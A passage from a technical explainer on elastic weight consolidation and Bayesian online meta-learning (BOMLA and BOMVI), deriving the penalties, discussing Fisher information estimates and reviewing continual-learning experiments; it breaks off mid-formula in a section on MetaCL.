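Weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss for a new task B. The penalty keeps the weights that mattered for the old task A near their old values while letting the others change. The learner stores a summary of A instead of its data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues derived the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for ordinary networks in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Yap and colleagues later adapted the idea to the starting point of a few-shot learner.

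### From old data to a penalty

The derivation treats the weights $\theta$ as uncertain. A prior is a probability distribution over the weights before the learner takes some data into account, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct labels in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Its negative logarithm is the usual training loss, so $L_B(\theta) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\theta)$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after tasks A and B is, in logarithms,

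$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\mathcal{D}_A)$$

The last term does not contain $\theta$, so it has no effect on which weights are most probable. Task A's data enter only through the middle term, the posterior after A. A learner that kept this distribution could discard A's data, use the distribution as its prior for B, and reach the same posterior as training on both datasets together. One set of weights might still have to compromise between the tasks, but the order of training would not matter.

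For a network with millions of weights, no computer can store the exact distribution. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, around its peak. Let $\theta^*_A$ be the weights after training on A, where the posterior is highest. The slope at a peak is zero, so a Taylor expansion to second order has no linear term:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A) + \text{constant}$$

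Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on A. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from $\theta^*_A$. It is also the precision (inverse variance) of the Gaussian. If the loss rises steeply as a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly and its precision is high.

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so EWC simplifies it. It replaces $H$ with $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in A and $F$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, justifies this step by assuming that the network predicts task A almost perfectly. EWC then drops every entry off the diagonal, which leaves one importance score $F_i$ per weight. A setting $\lambda$ takes the place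 of $N_A$, because the Laplace approximation tends to be overconfident when data are limited and $\lambda$ allows the experimenter to correct for this. The loss for training on B becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that anchor the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs for more important weights. They expect a good solution for task B to lie close to the old one because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a uniform penalty protected performance on task A fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn task B. *Fishers for Free* (2025) also found that scaling the penalty for each weight clearly helped.

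From the third task on, it matters where the penalties on weight changes are centred. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a separate penalty for each old task, and Huszár showed that this counts the earliest data more than once. Suppose a single weight has its best value at 0 for task A and at 4 for task B, and both tasks depend on it equally. Training on B with a quadratic penalty of matching strength centred at 0 leaves the weight at 2. During task C, separate penalties centred at 0 and 2 would together pull the weight towards 1, although the best compromise between A and B is still 2. This happens because A is counted twice, once in its own penalty and again in the value 2, which already reflects it. The consistent rule is to keep one penalty centred on the latest weights and add up the importance scores of all earlier tasks, which also keeps storage constant as the number of tasks grows.

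### How to compute the Fisher information

For the $i$-th weight, van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition as two nested averages:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]\right]$$

The outer average is over the old task's inputs, and the inner average is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, regardless of the true label. To compute the inner average for an input, one differentiates the log probability of each possible label with respect to the weight, squares the derivative, multiplies it by the probability the model gives that label, and sums over the labels. This needs only first derivatives, which take little compute, and squaring ensures that no importance score is negative.

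If a yes-or-no classifier gives probability $p$ to "yes", and a weight adds directly to the raw score behind that probability, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the weight is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". The Fisher information is the expected square of this derivative, $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided ($p=0.5$) but only 0.0099 when it is confident ($p=0.99$), because a small change to the weight then hardly changes $p$.

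Many implementations skip the inner average and use only the true label, which gives the empirical Fisher. If the true label is "yes" and $p=0.99$, the empirical Fisher equals $(1-p)^2 = 0.0001$, about a hundredth of the exact value. Van de Ven lists five ways to compute the Fisher information and suspects that the crudest is the most common. That method sums the gradients over a batch before squaring, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel to zero, whereas their separate squares would average 1. In his tests, the best $\lambda$ differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so a value copied from another paper is unreliable unless the two implementations match.

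Two papers address the small importance scores that EWC produces when predictions are confident. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, note that EWC measures importance at the end of a task, when networks are usually confident and correct on their training data. They flip the sign of the model's raw outputs during the measurement, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, which multiplies each example's contribution. Dividing by that square, plus a small constant for stability, removes most of the effect, and it raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points on one image benchmark.

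The same weakness could matter for few-shot learners. If a learner classifies handwritten characters almost perfectly after adaptation, its weights would get low empirical importance scores for that task. The starting point would then have little protection when training moves on to photographs, and the learner could easily forget the characters.

Even when the importance scores are calculated exactly, they describe the network at a single setting of its weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned an Atari game. Some of the noise was confined to directions in which the Fisher information was zero, so it should have done no harm. It lowered the game score as much as noise shaped to match the importance scores. They concluded that the method underestimates the importance of some weights.

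### Importance after adaptation

In an ordinary network, EWC protects the same weights that make the predictions. A MAML learner makes its predictions with the adapted weights $\theta'$, not the starting point $\theta$. Its predictions before adaptation are guesses, so their sensitivity to $\theta$ matters little. It is more useful to measure how much a change in $\theta$ would hurt the query predictions after adaptation.

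The chain rule gives the answer. Yap and colleagues write the Fisher information for $M$ tasks as

$$\tilde{F} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[J_m\, g_m\, g_m^\top J_m^\top\right]$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta'_m)$ with respect to the adapted weights, and $J_m = \partial\theta'_m/\partial\theta$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that measures how far the adapted weights move when the starting point moves. This differs from the ordinary Fisher information in two ways. The gradients come from the adapted weights, and the Jacobian then converts them into sensitivities to the starting point. For one inner step of size $\alpha$,

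$$J_m = I - \alpha\nabla^2_\theta L(\theta, S_m)$$

This is the factor that appears in MAML's outer gradient, the identity matrix minus the step size times the curvature of the support loss.

If the support loss has curvature $h$ along a direction in weight space, adaptation multiplies a small shift of the starting point in that direction by $1-\alpha h$, and the direction's importance by the square of that factor. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $h=2$, the factor is 0.2 and the importance falls to 4% of what it would otherwise be. The support examples largely determine the weights in this direction, so the learner can recover from a bad start without the penalty. Where the support loss is flat, the factor is 1, so adaptation cannot correct a shift and only the penalty can prevent it.

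A single $\lambda$ cannot correct for leaving out the Jacobian. If the factor were the same for every weight, a smaller $\lambda$ would be enough. But the factor may be 0.2 in one direction and 1 in another, and an ordinary Fisher penalty would then be 25 times too strong in the first direction relative to the second. It would restrict changes to a part of the starting point that adaptation can fix anyway, which reduces plasticity without protecting anything useful.

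The size of the correction in practice is less clear. MAML reaches almost the same accuracy without second derivatives, which suggests that the Jacobian is often close to the identity. Finn and colleagues suggest this is because networks with rectified linear units are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives may be close to zero. This explanation is incomplete, since the cross-entropy loss used for classification is curved even when the network is exactly linear. If the Jacobian is nearly the identity, the part of the correction that matters would be measuring the gradients at the adapted weights.

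*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) argues that training with an ordinary Fisher penalty resembles a MAML update on the old tasks. The argument relies on the weights staying in a region where the loss on the old tasks is low, so that the gradient on an old task is about the same before and after adaptation. This assumption is reasonable for a sequence of similar tasks, but a change from drawn characters to photographs may well push the starting point out of that region.

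### BOMLA: a Gaussian around the starting point

Yap and colleagues' method, Bayesian online meta-learning with Laplace approximation (BOMLA), handles a sequence of datasets, each with its own task distribution. It keeps a Gaussian over the starting point, with a mean $\mu_t$, which is the starting point after dataset $t$, and a precision matrix $\Lambda_t$, which determines how strongly to hold the starting point near $\mu_t$.

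The method begins with Bayes' rule again, but it splits the new dataset into its support sets $S$ and query sets $Q$:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_{1:t+1}) \propto p(Q\mid\theta,S)\;p(S\mid\theta)\;p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_{1:t})$$

The last factor is the posterior from the earlier datasets, which now acts as the prior. The first factor is the probability of the query labels for a learner that starts at $\theta$ and has seen the support sets. In general, adaptation could lead from one starting point to many possible adapted weights, and this factor would be an average over all of them:

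$$p(Q\mid\theta,S) = \int p(Q\mid\theta')\,p(\theta'\mid\theta,S)\,d\theta'$$

Yap and colleagues choose the MAML inner loop, which always produces the same $\theta'$ from a given starting point and support set. The integral then reduces to $p(Q\mid\theta')$, the ordinary query likelihood after adaptation.

Taking negative logarithms, replacing the old posterior with its Gaussian and averaging over $M$ sampled tasks gives the quantity that the outer loop minimises:

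$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(\theta'_m, Q_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(\theta, S_m) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\mu_t)^\top\Lambda_t(\theta-\mu_t)$$

The query loss after adaptation is MAML's objective. The quadratic penalty is the same as EWC's, except that it can use a full matrix, while EWC uses one number per weight.

The support loss before adaptation has no counterpart in MAML. It arises because Bayes' rule uses all the data, including the support sets. But if each task assigns its labels at random, the best a fixed network can do on a 5-way task is to give every label a probability of 20%, for a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Training on this term therefore can't add much information about particular classes to the starting point. Its main effect is probably to discourage a starting point that favours some labels before adapting to any examples.

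For each dataset, the procedure is as follows:

1. Meta-train on the new dataset by minimising the three-part objective. Yap and colleagues used 5,000 outer steps with 32 tasks each.
2. Store the resulting starting point as the new mean $\mu_{t+1}$.
3. Sample further tasks from the dataset (5,000 in their experiments), adapt to each one and estimate the curvature $\tilde{H}$ of the query loss with respect to the starting point, using $\tilde{F}$ as a stand-in.
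4. Update the precision and discard the data:

$$\Lambda_{t+1} = \lambda\tilde{H}_{t+1} + \Lambda_t$$

Each dataset adds its curvature to the precision, so the Gaussian keeps narrowing in the directions that matter for any dataset so far. Storage and training time per dataset don't depend on how many datasets came before. The method uses one penalty around the latest weights, as Huszár recommends.

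The method takes its precision update from *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018), which developed it for ordinary networks. The update multiplies the new curvature by $\lambda$, whereas EWC multiplies the whole penalty. Ritter et al. chose this because a multiplier on the penalty would become part of the posterior and apply again at every later dataset. With $\lambda=100$, the penalty during the third dataset would then weight the second dataset's curvature by 100 and the first one's by 10,000. Multiplying each new curvature once gives both a weight of 100.

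A larger $\lambda$ makes the Gaussian narrower, which protects performance on old datasets but hampers learning on new ones. Ritter and colleagues also use $\lambda$ to check the approximation. If the approximation were good, the natural value of $\lambda$ would be 1, so a best value far from 1 indicates that the approximation misjudges the uncertainty. This check is less direct for BOMLA, which averages its losses over tasks, because $\lambda$ may also have to compensate for differences in the amount of data and in how the implementation scales the loss.

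BOMLA also departs from a strict Laplace approximation. The precision update includes the curvature of the query loss but not that of the support loss, although both are part of the objective. The stored precision therefore gives each dataset less weight than it had while the learner was training on it.

Another limitation comes from EWC itself. The learner measures each dataset's curvature once, at the starting point it had then, and never updates it. Wiest notes that a fixed matrix cannot follow changes in the network's sensitivities as the weights move. In one experiment, Ritter and colleagues recomputed all the old curvatures at the latest weights and found no significant difference, but they used an ordinary network and versions of a single digit dataset.

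### One step and small blocks

$\tilde{H}$ is still hard to compute because the learner takes several inner steps, and the Jacobian of several steps is a product of matrices, each with its own curvature. Yap and colleagues therefore compute $\tilde{H}$ as if the learner took a single step, citing Finn and colleagues' finding that the first step brings most of the improvement.

The one-step approximation may overstate some importance scores considerably. For photographs, Yap and colleagues used five inner steps of size 0.1 in meta-training. In a direction with a constant support curvature of 2, five steps multiply a shift by $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ and its importance by $0.33^2 \approx 0.11$. The approximation multiplies the importance by $0.8^2 = 0.64$, about six times as much. The error is smaller in flatter directions, and Omniglot has no error of this kind because the learner took one step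 in meta-training.

Yap and colleagues also omit the step size $\alpha$ from their formula for the Jacobian, as if it were 1, although they list values between 0.1 and 0.4 in their settings. This may only be a slip in the notation, but it would matter to anyone who implemented the formula as printed. For a direction with curvature 1, the printed formula gives a Jacobian of $1-1=0$, so the penalty would not protect that direction.

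The other obstacle is the size of the matrix. Storing only the diagonal takes little memory but leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, so that all four entries of their Fisher matrix are 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output, and the full penalty is correctly 0. Raising both weights by 1 changes the output by 2, and the full penalty is 2. The diagonal penalty is 1 in both cases, so it discourages the harmless change as much as the harmful one.

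BOMLA uses a middle course that Ritter and colleagues also used. It ignores interactions between layers but keeps those between weights in the same layer. The matrix then consists of one block per layer, and a shortcut makes each block affordable. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight from input $c$ to unit $r$ is the product $a_c g_r$, where $a_c$ is the activation of the input and $g_r$ is the gradient at the unit. The entry for a pair of weights is therefore the average of $a_c a_{c'} g_r g_{r'}$. The approximation replaces it with the average of $a_c a_{c'}$ times the average of $g_r g_{r'}$. In matrix form,

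$$F_\ell \approx A_{\ell-1}\otimes G_\ell$$

where $A_{\ell-1}$ collects the averages for the inputs to layer $\ell$, and $G_\ell$ those for the gradients at its units. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The product rule is exact for a single example and approximate for an average over many.

An inner convolutional layer in the network of Yap and colleagues has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels acting on 64 input channels, which gives 36,864 weights, excluding biases. A full block for this layer would have about 1.36 billion entries, while the two Kronecker factors, of sizes 576 × 576 and 64 × 64, have about 336,000 together. The learner can compute the penalty from these two factors without building the full block.

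The Jacobian complicates this structure because it puts a matrix on each side of the Fisher block. With a Kronecker approximation for the support curvature too, the block for one task becomes

$$(I-\alpha A\otimes G)(\tilde{A}\otimes\tilde{G})(I-\alpha A\otimes G)^\top$$

Here $A$ and $G$ come from the support loss at the starting point, and $\tilde{A}$ and $\tilde{G}$ come from the query predictions at the adapted weights. The product of two Kronecker products is a Kronecker product, so multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of four Kronecker products. Yap and colleagues then average each factor separately over the sampled tasks, which avoids storing a set of factors for each task but adds another approximation.

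### BOMVI: a spread for every weight

The Laplace approximation finds the best starting point and then works out the uncertainty around it, while variational inference fits the uncertainty during training. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, applied variational inference to ordinary networks that learn a sequence of tasks. Yap and colleagues built their second algorithm, Bayesian online meta-learning with variational inference (BOMVI), on this work.

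BOMVI gives every weight in the starting point its own Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d$, and treats the weights as independent. Together these form a distribution $q(\theta)$. The outer loop adjusts all the means and standard deviations to minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[L(\theta'_m,Q_m)\right] + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[L(\theta,S_m)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_t)$$

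The two loss terms match BOMLA's but are averages over starting points drawn from $q$. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, here from the distribution $q_t$ left by the earlier datasets. For one weight it is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The $(\mu-\mu_t)^2$ term is an EWC penalty with strength $1/\sigma_t^2$, so a weight that the earlier data left uncertain can change easily. The remaining terms keep the new standard deviation close to the old one unless the new data support a change.

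The objective has no $\lambda$ to tune. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview, describes having few such settings as an advantage on a stream, where choosing them would require validation data. The method is exact if the true posterior belongs to the chosen family of distributions, but it rarely does. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors from repeated approximations may build up until the network forgets old tasks.

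Computing the average query loss directly would mean drawing many starting points from $q$, running the inner loop from each one and averaging the results. Yap and colleagues drew 20 samples, so this would take 20 separate adaptations per task, with outer gradients passing back through all of them. The estimate would also be noisy.

The local reparameterisation trick is a standard remedy for the noise from sampling weights. If the weights entering a unit are independent Gaussians, their weighted sum is also Gaussian, and one can sample that sum directly for each example instead of sampling thousands of weights. But the trick requires the adapted weights to be Gaussian, and in general they aren't, because the inner-loop gradient is a complicated function of the sampled starting point.

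BOMVI avoids this by taking the inner gradient at the mean of the distribution, whichever starting point it has sampled:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_{\mu} L(\mu, S)$$

The gradient no longer depends on the sample, so adaptation shifts the whole distribution by a fixed amount. If $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\theta'$ is Gaussian with the adapted mean and the same $\sigma$. One gradient calculation is enough for all the samples, and the trick can be used again.

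In the one-weight model, real adaptation multiplies the starting error by $\rho$, so it would also shrink the spread from $\sigma$ to $\rho\sigma$. BOMVI's shortcut leaves the spread at $\sigma$, which makes the uncertain starting point look more harmful than it is. Leaving the support loss aside, training on a new distribution then adds 1 to the precision $1/\sigma^2$, when it should add $\rho^2$. For the one-example learner with $\rho=0.8$, this is 1 instead of 0.64. For the 25-example learner with $\rho=0.14$, it is more than 50 times too much. BOMVI thus omits, for the spread, the Jacobian factor that BOMLA estimates, and as a result it may keep some weights too close to their old values.

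Like diagonal EWC, BOMVI ignores all interactions between weights. To support this choice, Yap and colleagues cite earlier work in which variational inference did worse when it modeled interactions within a layer than when it treated weights as independent, because modeling the interactions ruled out the trick that reduces noise.

### The penalty in the one-weight example

Take the one-weight model again, with centres at 0 for A and 4 for B, one example per task and $\rho=0.8$. After meta-training on A, the expected query loss on A rises away from the starting point of 0 with curvature $\rho^2 = 0.64$, which is the importance score that the Jacobian produces in this model. Leaving out constants and BOMLA's support loss, the outer loop now minimises

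$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2(\theta-4)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\rho^2\theta^2$$

The factor $\rho^2$ cancels, and the minimum is at

$$\theta = \frac{4}{1+\lambda}$$

| $\lambda$ | Starting point $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.52 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 4.55 |

Without the penalty, the learner forgets A. With $\lambda=9$ it remembers A but hardly learns B. With $\lambda=1$ the starting point ends up halfway and the learner does equally badly on both, with more than four times the loss it would have with a separate starting point for each distribution. BOMLA's support loss also pulls the starting point towards B, so reaching the halfway point would take $\lambda\approx 2.6$, but the possible trade-offs between A and B are the same.

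The outcome is much better if A and B depend on different weights, because weight consolidation lets weights that don't matter for A change freely. Suppose the starting point has two weights. A's loss depends only on the first, and B's loss depends only on the second and is lowest when that weight is 4. The second weight then has zero importance for A. Training on B moves it to 4 and leaves the first weight unchanged, so the loss is 0.40 on both distributions. A uniform penalty of the same strength would stop the second weight at 2 and raise the loss on B to 1.68, with no benefit to A.

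No choice of $\lambda$ helps when the two distributions need different values of the same weight. If their centres are a distance $d$ apart, the increases in loss on A and B add up to at least $\rho^2d^2/4$. At $d=4$ this minimum is 2.56, reached at the halfway point, where each loss rises by 1.28. For the 25-example learner, which relies less on its starting point, the same halfway point adds only 0.04 to each loss.

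Errors in approximating the posterior can't fully explain the trade-off between old and new datasets, although Yap and colleagues attribute it to them. The loss in the one-weight model is exactly quadratic, so the Laplace approximation introduces no error, yet the trade-off remains. A better approximation helps the learner find spare capacity where it exists, but if two distributions needed different values of the same weight, even the exact posterior would peak at a compromise.

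The difficulty also grows with the length of the sequence. In the one-weight model with $\lambda=1$, the starting point after each distribution is the average of all the centres so far, so the second distribution moves it halfway to its own centre and the tenth moves it only a tenth of the way. *NORACL* (2026) repeats a derivation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues for a fixed-size network under EWC and finds the same pattern, in which the share of new information the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. It proposes letting the network grow.

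One starting point cannot be close to two distant distributions, however carefully the learner protects it. In simulations, *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) found that sharing a single prior across all tasks did more and more harm, compared with learning each task from scratch, as the new tasks moved further from the training tasks. *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem by keeping several sets of starting weights and choosing among them according to the task.

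## How well weight consolidation works

Yap and colleagues ran the most direct test of weight consolidation in a few-shot learner. They meta-trained one model on five image datasets in turn and, as training went on, checked how well it could still learn new classes from the earlier datasets.

### Five datasets in a row

The sequence began with Omniglot characters, followed by four sets of colour photographs: CIFAR-FS, miniImageNet, VGG-Flowers (102 kinds of flower) and Aircraft (100 aircraft models). Yap and colleagues meta-trained the model on 5-way 1-shot tasks, for 5,000 outer steps per dataset. Each test used 100 tasks made from a dataset's held-out classes, with three inner steps for Omniglot and ten for photographs. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds.

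Yap and colleagues compared BOMLA and BOMVI, their Laplace and variational methods, with three learners that don't consolidate weights. Sequential MAML trains only on the newest dataset. Training on everything restarts from random weights whenever a dataset arrives and runs MAML on all the datasets so far. Follow the Meta-Leader also keeps the old data and samples from it, but its inventors tested it on tasks it had already trained on, so Yap and colleagues changed the evaluation to use new classes.

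| Learner | Keeps old data | Accuracy on earlier datasets | Accuracy on the newest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MAML | No | Falls sharply | Best of all |
| Training on everything | Yes | Holds up | Good, after longer training |
| Follow the Meta-Leader | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| BOMLA, $\lambda=100$ | No | Holds up | Slightly below sequential MAML |
| BOMVI | No | Holds up, but below BOMLA | Below sequential MAML |

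BOMLA thus kept most of its few-shot ability on old datasets without storing any of their pictures, though it did slightly worse on new ones. Yap and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves, which clearly show the large gaps between learners. Small gaps are less reliable, because if accuracy varied by ten points from task to task, the average over 100 tasks in a single run would be uncertain by about one point.

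The comparison lacks a MAML learner with an ordinary EWC penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the more elaborate features, the Jacobian correction and the layer-by-layer blocks, contribute to BOMLA's performance. It also lacks a learner that replays a small, fixed number of old pictures, which is the obvious low-resource alternative. The datasets came in only one order, with a single change from drawings to photographs at the start, and every later change was from one kind of photograph to another.

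A shorter sequence went through two sets of drawings, Omniglot and then miniQuickDraw, a sample of sketches in 345 categories by players of an online drawing game, before moving to the photographs of CIFAR-FS. BOMLA forgot almost nothing about Omniglot while it trained on miniQuickDraw. Sequential MAML's accuracy on both sets of drawings dropped noticeably once it trained on CIFAR-FS. BOMLA and BOMVI avoided most of this loss but did slightly worse than sequential MAML on CIFAR-FS. These results fit the one-weight model, in which the damage grows with the distance between the old and new task distributions.

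### Choosing the strength of the penalty

BOMLA's results depend heavily on $\lambda$, the factor by which the learner multiplies each dataset's curvature before adding it to the stored precision. With $\lambda=1$, BOMLA learned new datasets well but forgot old ones. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, it remembered the old datasets but learned the new ones poorly. $\lambda=100$ gave the best compromise in both sequences. Yap and colleagues found this value by running whole sequences with each setting, which a learner on a live stream cannot do.

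The best value was very different in another experiment, where the task distribution did not change. The experiment used only Omniglot, divided by alphabet: 35 for training, 7 for validation and 8 for the final test. Each training task had five characters from one alphabet, and no two tasks shared characters. The tasks arrived one at a time, with 50 training passes on each. After each task, Yap and colleagues measured 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the test alphabets.

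BOMLA and BOMVI improved as tasks arrived and outperformed the other learners. Sequential MAML improved less. Training on everything did not improve, even though it had access to all the earlier tasks. Yap and colleagues attribute this to its failure to learn the structure that tasks share, and note that training on everything had far more data in the five-dataset sequence. So a learner can benefit from consolidation even when the distribution doesn't change, if it has only one small task to train on at a time.

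The best $\lambda$ in this experiment was 0.01, which is 10,000 times smaller than before. The number of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Omniglot has about 32 characters per alphabet, so 35 alphabets would yield roughly 200 tasks, and every task adds curvature to the penalty. In the one-weight model, the 200th task would move the starting point only 1/200 of the way to its own ideal weight with $\lambda=1$, but a third of the way with $\lambda=0.01$. A real network needs to be able to keep moving its starting point, because it begins from random weights and the curvature measured after its first few tasks is a poor guide to which weights will matter later.

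### Why the Laplace version did better

Yap and colleagues attribute BOMLA's advantage over BOMVI to a better approximation of the posterior, since only BOMLA accounts for interactions between weights. BOMVI must also estimate its objective from random samples of the weights, which makes its gradients noisy.

Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison was not very even. Yap and colleagues could tune BOMLA's $\lambda$, and BOMVI had no equivalent. They also lowered BOMLA's outer learning rate during training on the photographs and sketches, but kept BOMVI's constant. BOMVI's shortcut for adaptation also overstates how much an uncertain starting point matters, as the previous section explained. The result therefore shows that one implementation outperformed another, but doesn't settle which kind of approximation is better.

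BOMVI's uncertainty is easy to inspect because it stores one standard deviation per weight. As training moved through the five datasets, uncertainty about the weights generally fell, especially in the first two convolutional layers. Most weights in the last convolutional layer stayed uncertain, which left them free to change. Yap and colleagues explain that layers near the output need larger adjustments to handle tasks from different datasets. They expect the same pattern in BOMLA, whose matrices were too large to plot.

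A weight's spread also stays wide when the data do little to constrain it, so a weight the network hardly uses would look as flexible as one that adapts to each task. Early layers that become fixed can also make learning harder if a later dataset needs different basic features. This might help explain why, in tests by Inamdar and colleagues, EWC became steadily worse at learning future tasks from a few examples.

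### Curvature that goes out of date

The main technical criticism of these methods is that they measure each task's curvature only once. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meta Continual Learning Revisited* that the error grows as later tasks move the weights away from where the curvature was measured.

Suppose the loss on task A depends on one weight as $\frac{1}{4}w^4$, so the best value is 0. The curvature is $3w^2$, which is zero at the best value, so EWC would give this weight no protection. If task B moves the weight to 1, the curvature rises to 3, and at 2 it is 12. EWC still uses the stored importance of zero, so it does nothing to stop the weight from moving further.

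Wu and colleagues show that, under some approximations, EWC and its relatives all update the weights in the same way during task $j$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_{j-1})^{-1}\,\nabla L_j(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $H_i$ is the stored curvature for task $i$. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step in directions where the old losses curve steeply and allows large steps where they are flat. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate $H_i$.

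As a remedy, they store some old examples and use a MAML-like update. In the inner loop, the learner takes a few steps on the current task. In the outer loop, it measures the loss of the adapted weights on a mixture of current and stored examples, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the weights it started from. This gradient contains second derivatives at the current weights. Wu and colleagues show that the resulting update approximately follows the same rule, with up-to-date curvature in place of the stored matrices. The proof assumes that the adapted weights are already close to the best weights for all tasks so far, which is a strong assumption for a network that is forgetting.

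The drawback is noise. A small random sample of stored examples may contain none from some old tasks, in which case the learner underestimates the curvature for those tasks and changes important weights too much. Wu and colleagues' method, VR-MCL (variance-reduced meta-continual learning), smooths the outer gradient from step to step:

$$\hat{g}_b = g_b(\theta_b) + r\left(\hat{g}_{b-1} - g_b(\theta_{b-1})\right)$$

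In this formula, $g_b(\theta)$ is the outer gradient on the examples drawn at step $b$, and $\hat{g}_b$ is the smoothed version that the learner uses. The learner computes the gradient on the same examples at both the current and the previous weights, so part of the noise specific to those examples cancels. With the paper's setting of $r=0.25$, the variance settles at about 60% of its original value if the weights change little between steps.

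They tested the method on sequences of ordinary classification tasks, with a single pass through the data. At the end, the network had to choose among all the classes without being told the task. The figures below are final accuracies in per cent. Random guessing would give 10%, 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Stored examples | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | TinyImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
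| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| EWC with a single penalty | 0 | 17.1 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Experience replay | 1,000 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| La-MAML, an earlier meta-learned update | 1,000 | 33.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Meta-learned update, larger replay batches | 1,000 | 55.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| VR-MCL | 1,000 | 56.5 | 19.5 | 13.3 |

EWC did little better than no protection. This is weak evidence that stale curvature was the reason, because the better methods also had 1,000 old examples to train on. La-MAML had both the examples and up-to-date curvature, and still did worse than simple replay. Most of the improvement over La-MAML came from drawing larger batches of stored examples. This suggests that up-to-date curvature helps only if the learner can estimate it with little noise.

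The remedy doesn't transfer easily to BOMLA, which discards its old data and so cannot remeasure their curvature. Storing the data would remove the method's main advantage. It is also unclear how much the problem affects BOMLA. Ritter and colleagues' digit experiment suggested a small effect, but the move from characters to photographs is a much larger change. Liu and Chang's correction for overconfident predictions changes how the learner measures importance, so it would not keep the scores current either.

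### Consolidation with little data per task

Yap and colleagues' model adapted to each task from only one picture per class, but it could meta-train on many more, from 20 per class in Omniglot to 1,000 in miniQuickDraw. In *Learning Continually from Low-shot Data Stream*, Le, Wei and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that has no meta-training and gets only 10 or 20 pictures per class as each task arrives. Their method, MetaCL, makes two changes to an existing penalty such as EWC.

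MetaCL's first change is to the gradient for the new task. It splits each batch into small bundles, takes one step on each in turn, then returns to its starting weights and uses the average of those steps as the gradient. This favours weight updates that help on several bundles at once, so the network is less likely to fit the peculiarities of individual pictures.

The other change replaces the fixed weight on the penalty. Let $g_1$ be the gradient for the new task and $g_2$ the gradient of the penalty. MetaCL uses

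$$g = g_1 + s\,g_2, \qquad s = \max\left(0,\; -\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{g_2\cdot g_2}\right)$$

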